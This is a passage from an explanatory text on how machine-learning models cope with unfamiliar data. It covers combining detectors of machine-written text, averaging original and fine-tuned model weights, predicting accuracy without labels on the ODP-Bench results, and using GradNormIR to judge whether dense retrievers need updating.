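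The formula seems poorly suited to correcting overconfidence, because it gives the original detector the most weight when that detector is most confident. Suppose the original detector scores a human text and a machine text at 0.99 each, and the adapted detector scores them at 0.1 and 0.9. The combined scores are 0.972 and 0.988. The machine text now ranks higher, so a strict threshold can separate the two, but both scores are still far above the default of 0.5. The combination can therefore improve the ranking while leaving most of the false alarms at that default. A school would still need human texts from the new domain to set a stricter threshold.

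Shen and colleagues picked this formula after trying several on the same held-out domains, so the average gain may be somewhat too high. They also tested it on HC3, a separate collection of human and ChatGPT answers, where the original detector already did well. The combination raised recall from 0.896 to 0.921, but adaptation alone lowered it to 0.860.

Ordinary fine-tuning on data from the new source can recover much more. Further training on the benchmark's validation set for the FAID essays raised the plain RoBERTa detector's accuracy on them from 72.7% to 91.5%.

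### Averaging the original and the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the original model had, and a developer who has kept the original can recover some of them without new data. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple method in 2021, which mixes the two models' parameters one by one:

θ = (1 − α) × θ(original) + α × θ(fine-tuned)

If a parameter was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after it, α = 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either model, whereas Shen and colleagues' combination runs two detectors.

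For a linear classifier, averaging two models' parameters is the same as averaging their scores. Deep networks are not linear, and averaging two that started from different random parameters usually produces a useless network. Averaging can work after fine-tuning because both versions share a starting point, so most parameters still play the same role in each.

Wortsman and colleagues tested averaging on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Compared with earlier methods, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points on ImageNet and by 4 to 6 points on five shifted versions of it. An α of 0.5 was often close to the best choice, which helps developers who have no unfamiliar data to tune it on. These results are for images, so they don't show how much averaging would help a text classifier or a search model. Averaging also needs an original model that does well on the unfamiliar data. A network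 trained from scratch on known RNA structures has no such original, and Gemma 3 1B could barely translate before fine-tuning, so it had little earlier ability for averaging to recover.

### Predicting performance without labels

Some researchers try to predict a model's accuracy on new data from its outputs on unlabelled examples of that data. One method, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled familiar data to find the confidence threshold at which the share of items above it equals the model's accuracy. The predicted accuracy on new data is the share of new items above the same threshold. For example, if a model is 90% accurate on familiar data and 90% of its confidence scores on that data exceed 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 74% of its scores on the new data exceed 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 74%.

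Researchers can also use agreement between models to predict accuracy on unfamiliar data. On many datasets where accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so researchers can estimate the line without labelling the unfamiliar data.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 unfamiliar datasets, two of them text, with 1,444 trained models. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and true order of the models, and called a method effective if it exceeded 0.7. Here are six of the datasets:

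| Dataset | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificially corrupted photographs) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 2 of 9 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 of 9 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
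| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

(The paper counts three effective methods for each of the text datasets, but its own correlations show two, and the researchers did not run one of the ten methods on text.)

The methods work well on artificial corruption, the main test in earlier studies, but much less well on natural shifts. They do worst on Waterbirds, CheXpert and the face dataset CelebA, where the test items come from the group on which a shortcut misleads the model most. On CelebA, models that have learned to associate blond hair with women are confidently wrong about blond men. To check whether small subgroups were the problem, Yu and colleagues tested five methods on single categories of PACS, which have no strong shortcut. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, so shortcuts are the more likely cause of the poor results.

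This weakness matters because shortcuts are also a main cause of reversals. Average confidence would also have greatly overstated the accuracy of Shen and colleagues' detector on new domains, because the detector was nearly always certain and often wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods share this fault because they use evidence only from the model being evaluated, and it adds guidance from a separate general-purpose model. This guidance can help only if the second model does not rely on the same shortcut.

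### Spotting unfamiliar document collections

Search developers often have new documents before they have any queries. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, introduce GradNormIR, which estimates whether a dense retriever will cope with a new collection:

1. It treats a document as if it were a query and randomly blanks out 2% of the retriever's internal representation of it.
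2. It takes the eight most similar documents as right answers, and for each of them four similar but lower-ranked documents as wrong answers.
3. It computes the usual search-training loss and measures the size of its gradient, which shows how strongly training on this example would change the retriever's parameters.
4. It flags the document if the gradient is larger than the average for 3,000 documents from Natural Questions, on which all the tested retrievers had trained. It flags the whole collection if more than half of its documents exceed that level.

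The flagged documents were somewhat harder to find. One retriever, BGE, returned the relevant document among its first 100 results in 73% of cases overall and 65% of cases for flagged documents, averaged over ten BEIR collections. The difference was 28 percentage points on DBPedia, but on SciFact, where BGE found nearly all relevant documents, the flagged ones were no harder to find.

GradNormIR was more useful for choosing between retrievers. For each collection, Ko and colleagues used it to pick the one of four retrievers with the smallest share of flagged documents. Its choices had an average recall@100 of 77.5%, compared with 78.1% for the best possible choices and 74.3% for a method that uses a language model to generate queries. It picked the best retriever on five collections and came within one percentage point of the best on four others. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, its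 choice was 4.7 points below the best.

Ko and colleagues also simulated a growing archive by adding the ten collections one at a time. Retraining the retriever on only the six collections that GradNormIR flagged gave better results, from the sixth collection onwards, than retraining it on all ten, so some of the retraining did harm.

Ko and colleagues acknowledge that the method uses no real queries, so it can miss failures caused by unexpected questions, and that comparing all documents with each other takes a lot of computation in very large collections. GradNormIR also ranks only neural retrievers. BM25 has no network and so no gradient, so a developer still needs some labelled queries to find out whether it would beat all four candidates on a new collection.
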